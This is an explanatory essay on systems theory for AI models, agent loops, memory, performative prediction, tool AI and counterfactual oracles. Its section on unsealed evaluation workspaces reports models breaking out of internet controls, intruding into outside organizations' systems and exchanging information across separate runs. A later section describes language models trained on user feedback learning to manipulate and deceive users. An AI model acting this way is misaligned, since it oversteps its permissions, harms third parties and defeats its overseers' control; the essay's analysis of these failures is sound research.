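A call can also interact with something other than its user. Yu and Nathan explain that if the model outputs a request for a web search, the server pauses generation, runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and continues. The developer still sends one prompt and receives one text. But two identical prompts can give different texts if a web page changes between calls, so the text is a function of both the prompt and the search results. If the software picks tokens at random, the random draws count as inputs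 too.

### A conversation built out of separate calls

Suppose the first fix makes the report skip customers without orders, and the developer replies, "Don't leave them out. Show their average as zero." The developer could not have written that message before seeing the fix. The model's outputs affect its later inputs through the developer, so the model and the software that stores the conversation form a reactive system.

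The model itself doesn't have to remember anything. Anthropic's interface for developers is stateless by default, so each request has to contain the whole conversation so far. OpenAI likewise describes each request as independent and stateless in its guide to conversation state. Reich calls a system stateless if it has no internal state or its internal state never changes. A language model fits this definition because the billions of numbers it contains stay the same from one call to the next.

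Let *g* be the function that takes a transcript and returns the next reply, with any random draws held fixed. If the user's messages are *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, the replies are:

*r*₁ = *g*(*u*₁)

*r*₂ = *g*(*u*₁, *r*₁, *u*₂)

*r*₃ = *g*(*u*₁, *r*₁, *u*₂, *r*₂, *u*₃)

Each reply depends only on the user's messages up to that point, so the conversation computes a causal function *F* from the stream of messages to the stream of replies. The software that stores the transcript works much like the machine whose state is its entire input history, except that it also stores the replies so it doesn't have to recompute them.

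We can work out *F* from *g*, but not *g* from *F*. In an ordinary conversation, the model wrote all the earlier replies, but *g* also covers transcripts with replies it didn't write. Anthropic tells developers that they can write the earlier replies in a request themselves instead of using replies from Claude, its family of models. A developer could submit a transcript in which the assistant has already proposed deleting every customer without orders, and ask it to go ahead. If no series of user messages would lead the model to make that proposal, someone who tested it only by chatting with it would have no evidence of how it continues from there. The program that saved *x* in a private variable raised the same difficulty when it ran beside a neighbour.

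*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) classifies the way a language model generates responses as stateful, because it depends on context that builds up during a session. This is compatible with the word "stateless" in the companies' guides, which describe a request rather than a session.

### The loop that runs commands

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how software turns such calls into an agent. A program on the developer's computer sends the task to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is text that names a command to run. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

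For the crashing report, a run might go like this:

| Call | Output of the model | What the program adds to the next prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the files for "average" | The names of two files |
| 2 | Display the file that computes the report | The code, with its division by the number of orders |
| 3 | Change the code to skip customers without orders | Confirmation of the edit |
| 4 | Run the tests | One failure: a test expects every customer to appear |
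| 5 | Change the code to give those customers an average of zero | Confirmation of the edit |
| 6 | Run the tests | All tests pass |
| 7 | "The bug has been fixed." | Nothing, because the loop has ended |

Like the requests of an early Haskell program, the commands are only text until other software carries them out. But the edit in call 3 caused the failure that the model received after call 4. If the model had set the average to zero straight away, it would not have received that message.

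Most of this loop's input doesn't exist when it starts. The test results depend on edits that the model has yet to choose, so we can't describe the loop by what it does with an input that is complete in advance. Lamport classified interacting processes as reactive for this reason, even when the program they belong to computes a single answer. Unlike a lift controller, the loop does finish, and one could argue that it is transformational because it starts with a task and ends with a result. Bolin describes the closing message as the point where the agent's work is complete and control returns to the user. But the loop may also end without a result, because the closing message can be a question that the user has to answer before the work can continue.

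If we draw the system boundary around the loop, the files and the test programs, the commands and their results become internal. The run is then a function from a task and a set of files to a report and a new set of files. The original files are part of the input because the same request in another project would lead to a different fix. The changed files are part of the output, and Bolin notes that the code an agent writes or edits is often its main output. Tests that check today's date or download something would add further inputs.

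Miehling and colleagues draw the boundary differently. They define an agent as a language model with access to tools, treat the human as the source of the initial task and count the surrounding computers as part of the environment. The developer's files are then outside the boundary, so the agent is reactive. If the boundary encloses the files too, the same feedback between agent and files still occurs, but an observer who sees only the task and the report can't tell how many rounds it took.

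OpenAI's engineers have moved the boundary of a call in a similar way. To make Codex faster, they built a prototype that treated an agent's whole run as one long response. When the model output a tool call, the server paused, sent the call to the developer's computer, waited for the result and carried on generating. Yu and Nathan compare this to a web search, which the server runs itself. A bug fix that normally takes dozens of calls took one in the prototype, although the agent could be running the same commands on the same files. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much a deployment interacts with its surroundings. The version OpenAI released went back to separate requests, because developers had already written software that used them.

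### Where the memory is kept

An agent that fixes a bug over dozens of calls must track what it has already tried. Since the model retains nothing between calls, the record must be stored outside the model, and during 2026 the companies offered several places to store it.

In January, Codex kept the transcript on the developer's computer and sent all of it with every request. Bolin points out that the total data sent then grows with the square of the number of calls. If each of 50 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the computer sends 1,275,000 tokens, of which only 50,000 are new. The computation needed to run the model grows much more slowly, because each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before and the server can reuse its earlier work. To keep this reuse possible, Codex tries never to alter earlier parts of the transcript. If the developer changes the agent's permissions halfway through,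 for example, Codex adds a message about the change at the end.

The developer can't read all of this transcript, because OpenAI's server returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form. Codex sends it back with the next request. For customers who require OpenAI to store none of their data, Bolin writes, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the encrypted reasoning. That part of the agent's memory is therefore on the customer's computer, but only OpenAI can decode it.

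By April, Codex had moved most of its requests to connections that stay open. The server keeps the recent conversation in memory, and the developer's computer sends only what is new. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* offers the same arrangement. OpenAI can also store a conversation as a lasting object with its own identifier, so a developer can return to it from another device. Anthropic is testing a version that keeps a conversation on its server for five minutes after the last request.

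The model itself still has no memory. The saved state includes the earlier messages, which are still part of the input to each new call, and OpenAI still charges for them as input. But the request no longer has to contain them. A request with the full transcript specifies the model's whole input. If a request contains only "now run the tests" and the identifier of an earlier response, the rest of the input depends on what the server has stored. According to OpenAI, the same request returns an error if the server has dropped the earlier response and kept no other copy. To describe the server's replies as a function, we have to include its stored conversations in the system or count them as input.

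Files can preserve information after a connection ends. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, starts without the previous session's transcript, but knowledge carries over through instructions that people write and notes that the model writes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets developers build something similar. The model outputs requests to create, read, change or delete files, and the developer's software carries them out on storage the developer controls. For a long project, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a list of features, and that every later session read both at the start and update the log at the end.

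Whether the log belongs to the agent or to its environment depends on the boundary. The log is internal state, like the number stored by the running-total program, if the boundary encloses it and all the sessions, but it is input if the boundary encloses only one session. Treating the log as input is safer when other people can edit the file. Suppose a colleague marks the report as fixed while it still crashes. The next session may go on to other work, and nothing in its transcript would explain why.

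A model can process only a limited number of tokens in one call. When a long conversation approaches that limit, Codex replaces the transcript with a shorter list of items that is meant to represent it. The running-total program also keeps only a summary of its history and loses nothing it needs, but a summary of a debugging session may omit something that later calls need. If the developer said at the start not to touch the customer database and the summary omits this, later calls can't take it into account. The agent still computes a causal function of everything it has received, but it may be a different function from the one it would compute with the full transcript.

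### An agent started by a timer

Suppose the developer now schedules the agent to run the tests at two o'clock every morning and fix any failures. Nobody sends a message at that hour, so we might say that the agent starts itself.

Reich distinguishes clocked systems, which take a step when a clock signal triggers them, from unclocked systems, which take a step when an input arrives. Because he counts ticks as inputs, he can treat a clocked system as an unclocked one. If the clock is outside the boundary, the agent receives a tick at two o'clock and responds to it, as it would to a message from the developer. If the clock is inside, the agent begins to edit files at two o'clock without receiving any input. In a system without a clock signal, Reich interprets a step with an empty input as a spontaneous action. The software and the schedule are the same either way, so whether the agent "starts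 itself" depends on whether we count the clock as part of the system.

A clock lets the agent act when no message arrives, whether the clock is inside or outside the system boundary. Suppose the agent asks a colleague whether customers without orders should appear in the report, and the colleague never answers. An agent that runs only when a message arrives will wait forever. If a clock also sends it a daily tick, its input history becomes "task, tick, tick, tick", and it can send a reminder after the third tick.

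It also matters who sets the timer. A schedule that the developer fixes in advance produces a tick at two o'clock whatever the agent does. But an agent that can run commands may be able to add entries to the computer's scheduler, so that its output determines when it runs next. This is feedback if the clock is outside the system boundary, and a change of internal state if the clock is inside. Either way, the developer can't stop the agent just by not sending it any more messages, because the scheduled run will still happen unless someone cancels it.

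### When the workspace is not sealed

An analyst can choose to draw a boundary around the agent and its workspace, but can be wrong about whether anything else crosses it. Reich complains that the boxes people draw to represent systems are perhaps among the most frequent "lies" in computer science, because too often nobody can identify a function that connects the box's inputs to its outputs.

AI companies depend on such boxes when they evaluate their models. An agent receives a task in a workspace that is supposed to be isolated, and the testers' software scores the result, so the test can be described as "task in, score out". In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that this description had been false for some of the company's tests of hacking skills. It covers a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached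 the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three outside organizations. The prompts had stated that there was no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that provided the tests had known otherwise.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a separate incident in the same month. OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that should have been working separately also exchanged information.

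In Anthropic's case, the boundary was in the wrong place before any model started, because the testers didn't know about an existing connection. OpenAI had put controls in place, but its models' actions defeated them. If the agent inside the boundary can look for ways out, it may break the assumption that nothing else crosses the boundary, just as other drivers may break the assumption in the car example that they obey the traffic rules.

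A score from an unsealed workspace is no longer a function of only the task and the workspace, since it can also depend on what the agent found outside. It may also reflect the work of more than one agent. OpenAI writes that by communicating, its agents could pool their work and computing power across separate evaluations and do much more than any of them might have done alone. A tester who treats 200 such runs as 200 independent measurements will have too much confidence in the average. The score also leaves out part of the output, which includes anything the agent does to another organization's servers as well as the files it edits.

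An uneventful run doesn't provide much evidence that a workspace is sealed, because the record would look the same if a connection existed and the agent didn't use it. Testers therefore have to examine the connections as well as the results. Anthropic concludes that checking every possible path to the internet before the runs and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

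The testers had described the mistaken boundary in the prompt, so it also affected the models directly. Anthropic reports that the models mostly took the real systems to be part of the exercise, and it thinks they might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them about the internet access. When there were signs that the targets were real, the oldest of the three models carried on, another reasoned itself back into believing they were simulated, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

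For these runs the usable description is the reactive one, an agent loop in an environment that included more than the workspace. A transformational description would require widening the boundary to include the outside systems, which are servers that other people operate and that were dealing with other users throughout the run. The testers don't know what state those servers were in at the start and can't reset them to repeat the test.

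## A forecaster whose answers change what happens next

An agent loop affects its own later inputs by running commands. A system that only returns a number can also affect its later inputs if people act on that number. Suppose that every Friday a program publishes the probability that a town's only petrol station will run out of fuel over the weekend. The higher the forecast, the more drivers fill their tanks on Friday evening, and the more likely a shortage becomes.

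Let *p* be the forecast and *q* the probability of a shortage once drivers have read it, and suppose that

*q* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*.

A forecast of 0 then leaves the probability of a shortage at 0.2, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 0.7.

### Correcting the forecast

Suppose the program starts by publishing 0.8 every week. Shortages then occur on 60% of weekends, so its developers change the forecast to 0.6. With the lower forecast, fewer drivers fill up early, and shortages occur on 50% of weekends. The developers chose 0.6 using records from weekends when the forecast was 0.8, much as the recordings of human drivers came from journeys that the car's controller had not influenced.

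| Forecast | Resulting probability of a shortage |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 |
| … | … |
| 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each correction halves the forecast's distance from 0.4, the only forecast that equals the probability it produces. This makes 0.4 a fixed point, like the streams that solve the equations of Kahn's networks.

The developers could find the fixed point sooner. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that two corrections are enough when outcomes respond linearly to predictions. The forecast moved by 0.2 and then by 0.1, so a change in the forecast changes the probability by half as much. Since a forecast of 0.8 produced a probability of 0.6, the part of that probability that doesn't depend on the forecast is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. The fixed point is therefore 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

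### The forecast with the lowest error

Now suppose the developers want the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, and they take its influence on drivers into account. The outcome counts as 1 if there is a shortage and 0 if there isn't. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² otherwise, so its expected value is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q* − 2*pq* + *p*².

Substituting 0.2 + 0.5*p* for *q* gives an expected error of 0.2 + 0.1*p*, which is lowest when *p* is 0. The expected error is the sum of (*p* − *q*)², which comes from misstating the probability, and *q*(1 − *q*), which comes from chance.

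| Forecast | Probability of a shortage | Error from misstating it | Error from chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

A forecast of 0 is false, because the station still runs out on a fifth of weekends. The forecast has a lower error than the accurate one because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Drivers may welcome fewer shortages, but the score doesn't reward that. If the formula were *q* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, the expected error would be 0.3 − 0.1*p* and the best-scoring forecast would be 1. The probability of a shortage would then be 0.8, compared with 0.6 under the accurate forecast.

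### Feedback and selection

The program that publishes 0.4 and the program that publishes 0 are both constant functions. Both are transformational if we draw the system boundary around a single call. If the boundary also includes the developers and their records over many weekends, both programs are part of a feedback loop, because each forecast affects the data that the developers use to choose the next one.

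The developers chose the number differently for the two programs. When they corrected the forecast, they took the latest records as given and looked for the number that fitted them. When they minimized the error while accounting for the forecast's influence, they compared the outcomes that different forecasts would bring about. Only the second procedure selects outputs for their effect on the outcome.

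Such selection can happen without anyone intending the effect or knowing about it. Suppose the developers try a different forecast in each of a hundred similar towns for several years and keep the one with the lowest average error. With enough data they will keep the forecast of 0, even if they don't know that drivers read the forecasts.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

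Let *D*(θ) be the data that result when people act on the predictions of model θ, and let Risk(θ, *D*) be the average error of model θ on data *D*. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution:

- A model θ* is performatively stable if no model θ has a lower Risk(θ, *D*(θ*)).
- A model θ* is performatively optimal if no model θ has a lower Risk(θ, *D*(θ)).

To test for stability, we compare all models on the data that θ* produces, whereas to test for optimality, we compare each model on the data that it would produce. In the petrol example, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal. An optimal prediction has the lowest possible error, but it may still be inaccurate or benefit no one.

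The stable and optimal forecasts are closer together when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the probability that a coin lands heads depends partly on the forecast. If raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises that probability by 2 points, and the coin lands heads 60% of the time after a forecast of 0.5, then the stable forecast is 0.625 and the optimal one is about 0.667. The optimal forecast is again more extreme, because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is closer to 0 or 1.

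Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, divide the error of a new model into two parts, which they associate with learning and steering. Learning reduces the error on current data, while steering changes the data so that a lower error becomes possible. Suppose the petrol program currently publishes 0.4, with an expected error of 0.24. If shortages stayed as frequent as they are under that forecast, a forecast of 0 would have an expected error of 0.40, so learning alone would not lead the program to choose it. But publishing 0 makes shortages rarer, which lowers that forecast's expected error from 0.40 to 0.20.

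The 2025 paper *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* describes a stable predictor informally as one that the data resulting from its own forecasts cannot show to be suboptimal. In the petrol example, a forecast of 0 fails this test as soon as the station runs out, so comparing forecasts with observed frequencies would expose the steering.

The comparison is less useful when there are several stable forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate. Repeated correction leads to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it, and a run is far more likely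 in the second case. Nobody selected either forecast for its effect, so a forecast can do harm without such selection. Selection would make the outcome worse here, though, because the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 1, which by the same formula makes the probability of a run about 0.95.

### When corrections don't settle

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change what it predicted. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied in 1954 that a correct public forecast must exist if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. They reasoned that a continuous curve plotting outcome against forecast, drawn from the left side of a square to the right, must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

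Continuity can fail when people act only once a forecast reaches a threshold. Suppose a shortage is certain unless the station's manager orders an extra tanker, which the manager does whenever the forecast is at least 0.5. A forecast of 0 then leads to a shortage, so the developers change it to 1. That brings the tanker, which prevents the shortage, so they change the forecast back to 0, and the cycle never ends. Perdomo and colleagues use the same pattern to show that there may be no stable prediction. An optimal prediction of 0.5 still exists, although the event it predicts never happens. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often apply a threshold to a prediction.

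Even when the response to predictions is continuous, retraining may not converge if the response is too strong. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if changing the model changes the data little enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions on its shape. Hardt studies cases where the model's influence is larger. Suppose a platform gives more prominent places to videos that it expects people to watch for longer. One video's watch time is 2 minutes, due to its quality, plus 1.5 times the predicted watch time. If the first prediction is 2 minutes, retraining raises it to 5, then 9.5, then 16.25, and it keeps growing without limit.

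Hardt's remedy is to penalize large predictions. With a penalty that divides each new prediction by 4, the prediction settles at 0.8 minutes for this video and 1.6 for a video of twice the quality. Both predictions are much too low. People watch the first video for 3.2 minutes, for example. But the predictions still rank the videos by quality, which may be all the platform needs.

### Looking for a better score

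A strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives the honest forecast a better expected score than any other forecast, provided forecasts don't influence outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studies two simple models in which forecasts do influence outcomes. It shows that in both models, unless the probability is 0, 0.5 or 1, some small departure from the honest forecast improves the expected score under every strictly proper rule.

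For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to construct a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as we like, provided there is a known limit to the forecaster's influence. The rule penalizes errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained with it might forecast some probabilities badly. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is arbitrarily close to honest. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five outcomes, using squared error, the best-scoring list of probabilities differed from the true one by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists.

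They suggest instead holding the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing a forecast. The petrol program's developers did this when they corrected it against existing records, and some proposals for AI that only answers questions rely on related ideas. But a developer who sets up training this way may still accidentally select for the effects of forecasts.

### The hidden-incentive experiments of 2020

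Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how this can happen in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden from a learner that wouldn't learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training. Otherwise, it is revealed.

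In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0. The best prediction for both is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous choice, which it doesn't observe.

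| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the learner half a point in the current round and lowers its reward in the next by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current round's reward, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, something in the training has selected choices for their effect on later rounds.

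With ordinary training, learners almost never took either opportunity. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The reward was unchanged, but learners now often failed both tests, especially when populations were large and replacements frequent.

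A learner that has cooperated recently has a better starting position when the method compares rewards, so the method tends to copy it. This resembles the comparison of towns, which favoured the forecast of 0 because each forecast had already changed its own town. The effect occurred even when the method compared the learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation is correlated with higher rewards.

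A learner can pick up the same correlation without any population. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled on cooperating most of the time, although it too counted only current rewards. Without a specially chosen starting point, Q-learning always learned to defect, so the result shows only that such failures are possible.

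The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners among several copies of the environment, so a learner that cooperates improves the next round for whichever learner arrives after it and gains nothing itself. In both tests, this reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except that small populations with very short intervals still cooperated in up to 20% of rounds. Q-learning never settled on cooperation with context swapping.

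Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. When it put an article at the top for a user, that type of user became more interested in the topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

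Recommenders trained without population-based training also changed their users, because the researchers had built that influence into the environment, so the relevant comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with population-based training changed users more, which suggests that the method selected recommenders partly for making users easier to predict. Below 60%, they changed users less. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes. The researchers think it was unsuitable here because the copies of the environment drift apart, so a recommender that suits one audience may not suit the next.

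The experiments show that two systems trained on the same measure of performance can differ in whether their outputs are selected for their effects. They don't show how often real training selects outputs this way, and the recommender was far simpler than any commercial system.

### Recommenders and language models trained on responses

Not all later studies of systems that learn from their users concern this kind of selection. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. Among users who received the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

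Luo and colleagues attribute the increased use to the recommender's learning. Some users liked celebrity videos that the platform had rarely shown them, and the recommender then showed them more related content. Random assignment shows that the campaign increased use, but the explanation rests on less direct evidence from the platform's logs. If the explanation is right, this is a case of feedback in a working system. It doesn't show that training selected recommendations for changing what users would later want, because the recommender may have discovered a taste they already had, which in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms would be learning rather than steering.

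Language models can also influence their own training data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) considers systems that help generate and select their next training examples, and treats performative stability as a sensible target for them. A model is stable in this sense if further retraining would leave it unchanged. As the bank example shows, more than one model may be stable, so we would still need another basis for choosing between them.

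An experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, comes closer to selection for effects. They repeatedly retrained a small language model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks whether to do something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Simulated users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so training favoured advice because it led users to go ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often.

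Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. In another of their settings, the model gives a single reply to a user who already wants to do something harmful and approves of encouragement. The model can earn approval by saying what the user wants to hear, without changing the user's later behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and gave the others appropriate advice.

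Adding safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the manipulation that the training had selected for.

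## Proposals for AI that only answers questions

The petrol program only published a number, but its developers could end up selecting that number for its effect on drivers. So anyone who proposes to make powerful AI safe by having it only answer questions has to say where the system ends and what must be true at that boundary.

One procedure can test all such proposals. A user asks the system what to do next, does it, reports the result and asks again. For example, a bakery owner who sells 600 loaves a week and wants to sell 1,000 might ask a program for advice every Monday and follow it.

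| Week | Answer | Loaves sold that week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open an hour earlier | 700 |
| 2 | Advertise at the railway station | 690 |
| 3 | Cancel the advertisement and supply the café next door | 840 |
| 4 | Deliver to nearby offices | 1,010 |

The program's answer in week 3 reverses a step that failed in week 2. The owner and program together choose actions over time to reach a goal, so the pair is an agent. But the program itself may contain no sales target, because the owner can state the target in every question. If the owner asked how to sell fewer loaves, the same program would help with that. The program can therefore have no goals even though the bakery run on its advice does.

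### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he criticized the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow, change or ignore. He grants that one could fit a utility function, a numerical measure of preference, to the program's actions, as to any set of actions. But he says no single quantity drives its operation, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

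Karnofsky expressed the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. In both, the program first calculates which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a fixed data set D. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including A's likely effects and the other high-scoring options. An agent executes A. Programmers can choose the tool's version of the second step wherever they can separate that step from the calculation, and he believed they could separate the two in nearly all modern software.

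Karnofsky's boundary includes the calculation and the display but not the user. In the bakery, P is weekly sales. An owner who always follows the advice carries out the action that the program only recommends, so owner and program together do what the agent version does. Karnofsky makes his safety claim for the program and doesn't discuss this larger system, although one of his replies to objections comes close. Some people had objected that a tool might have to act to collect data. He answers that it can recommend what to collect, and that developers can gradually let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps have proved reliable. Each review they drop moves some of the execution inside the boundary.

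For the claim about the program to hold, the summary must inform the owner without steering them. In his reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute questioned whether it would. He argued that "summarize" sounds harmless in English, but a program needs a rule for choosing what to display. A chess computer's full answer to "why this move?" is a tree of billions of positions, from which a short explanation has to be picked. Two possible rules would both select explanations for their effects. A rule that favours explanations leading to good results may pick a false one that makes the owner act well. A rule that favours explanations that make the owner's predictions accurate may pick one that brings about the predicted outcome.

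Yudkowsky didn't claim that every such tool would fail, and he granted that a planner that can't rewrite itself avoids some problems. But he thought that building one safely would take much the same skills as building a safe agent. His objection matters little for Google Maps, which displays routes by a rule that programmers wrote in advance, and more for systems whose developers don't write the steps themselves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this. A language model's commands are only text, so developers can still delete the code that carries them out, but this doesn't rule out that training selected the text for its effect on readers.

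In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen expects people to give up tools even if tools are safer. If human review takes half the time of each decision in automated share trading, improving the program can't make decisions more than twice as fast. Competing firms therefore have a reason to remove the reviewer. Gwern also argues that agents will be better at learning and inference, because they can choose which data to collect and how long to spend on a calculation. He adds that an agent can at least match a tool, since it can always limit itself to giving answers. This assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

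These arguments are about what people will build and don't settle whether tools are safer. So far, developers have moved in the direction Gwern expected. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes increasingly powerful agents that pursue goals with much less human oversight.

Gwern also objects to Karnofsky's boundary. Anyone who asks for directions intends to drive, and he calls the drivers "appendages" of the tool. When many drivers follow the program's routes, they change the traffic it predicts. If each of them takes the route that is fastest for one car, everyone's journey can take longer.

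*Tools want to become agents* makes a further argument, which applies even to the first question in the bakery. The best plan makes the most effective use of the owner's resources, which include the program, so the highest-scoring answer may be "let the program set the prices and place the orders". The program can give this answer just by ranking the options accurately, without wanting anything.

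### The counterfactual oracle

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Karnofsky distinguished his tool from oracles because the discussions he had seen described an oracle as an agent trapped in a box. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately starts from that picture. It assumes an oracle of unlimited intelligence that maximizes its reward, would get the highest reward by escaping, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. Because this oracle has goals, the paper arranges its rewards so that it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

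Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. In a small random share of cases, the system hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic judge then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. In all other cases the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. Let *F* be the quantity to predict, *o* the oracle's answer and *S* a proper scoring rule, and let *I* be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

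*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*).

The oracle's best answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure. The oracle would gain no reward by persuading people to release it, because they read its answer only when the reward is zero.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the profits are 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people read it, a company's profit is 0.7 times what it would otherwise have been, plus 0.6 times the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the counterfactual forecast is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. During training, the network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for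 published ones.

This drawback is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that if we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to prevent themselves from coming true. A baker who reads that the oven would have failed on Thursday can call an engineer on Wednesday. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model world the system uses for planning.

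To use a counterfactual oracle in the bakery test, the owner needs forecasts of what each possible action would achieve. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss the similar question of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer that question well only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. So in erased weeks, the bakery would have to try one of the actions without advice, perhaps choosing it at random. In other weeks, the owner takes the action with the highest forecast, reports the sales and asks again. Together, the owner and the oracle still pursue 1,000 loaves, but the oracle has no incentive to steer the owner because it gets no reward in the weeks when the owner reads its answers.

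Repeated questions can interfere with this arrangement. Suppose the owner asks in week 1 about sales in three months, then asks more questions every week. Even if the system erases the first answer, the owner reads and acts on later ones, which affects the sales figure that the judge will use. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against the similar mistake of asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle may anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The owner can avoid the problem by asking only about the coming week and waiting for the sales figures before asking again.

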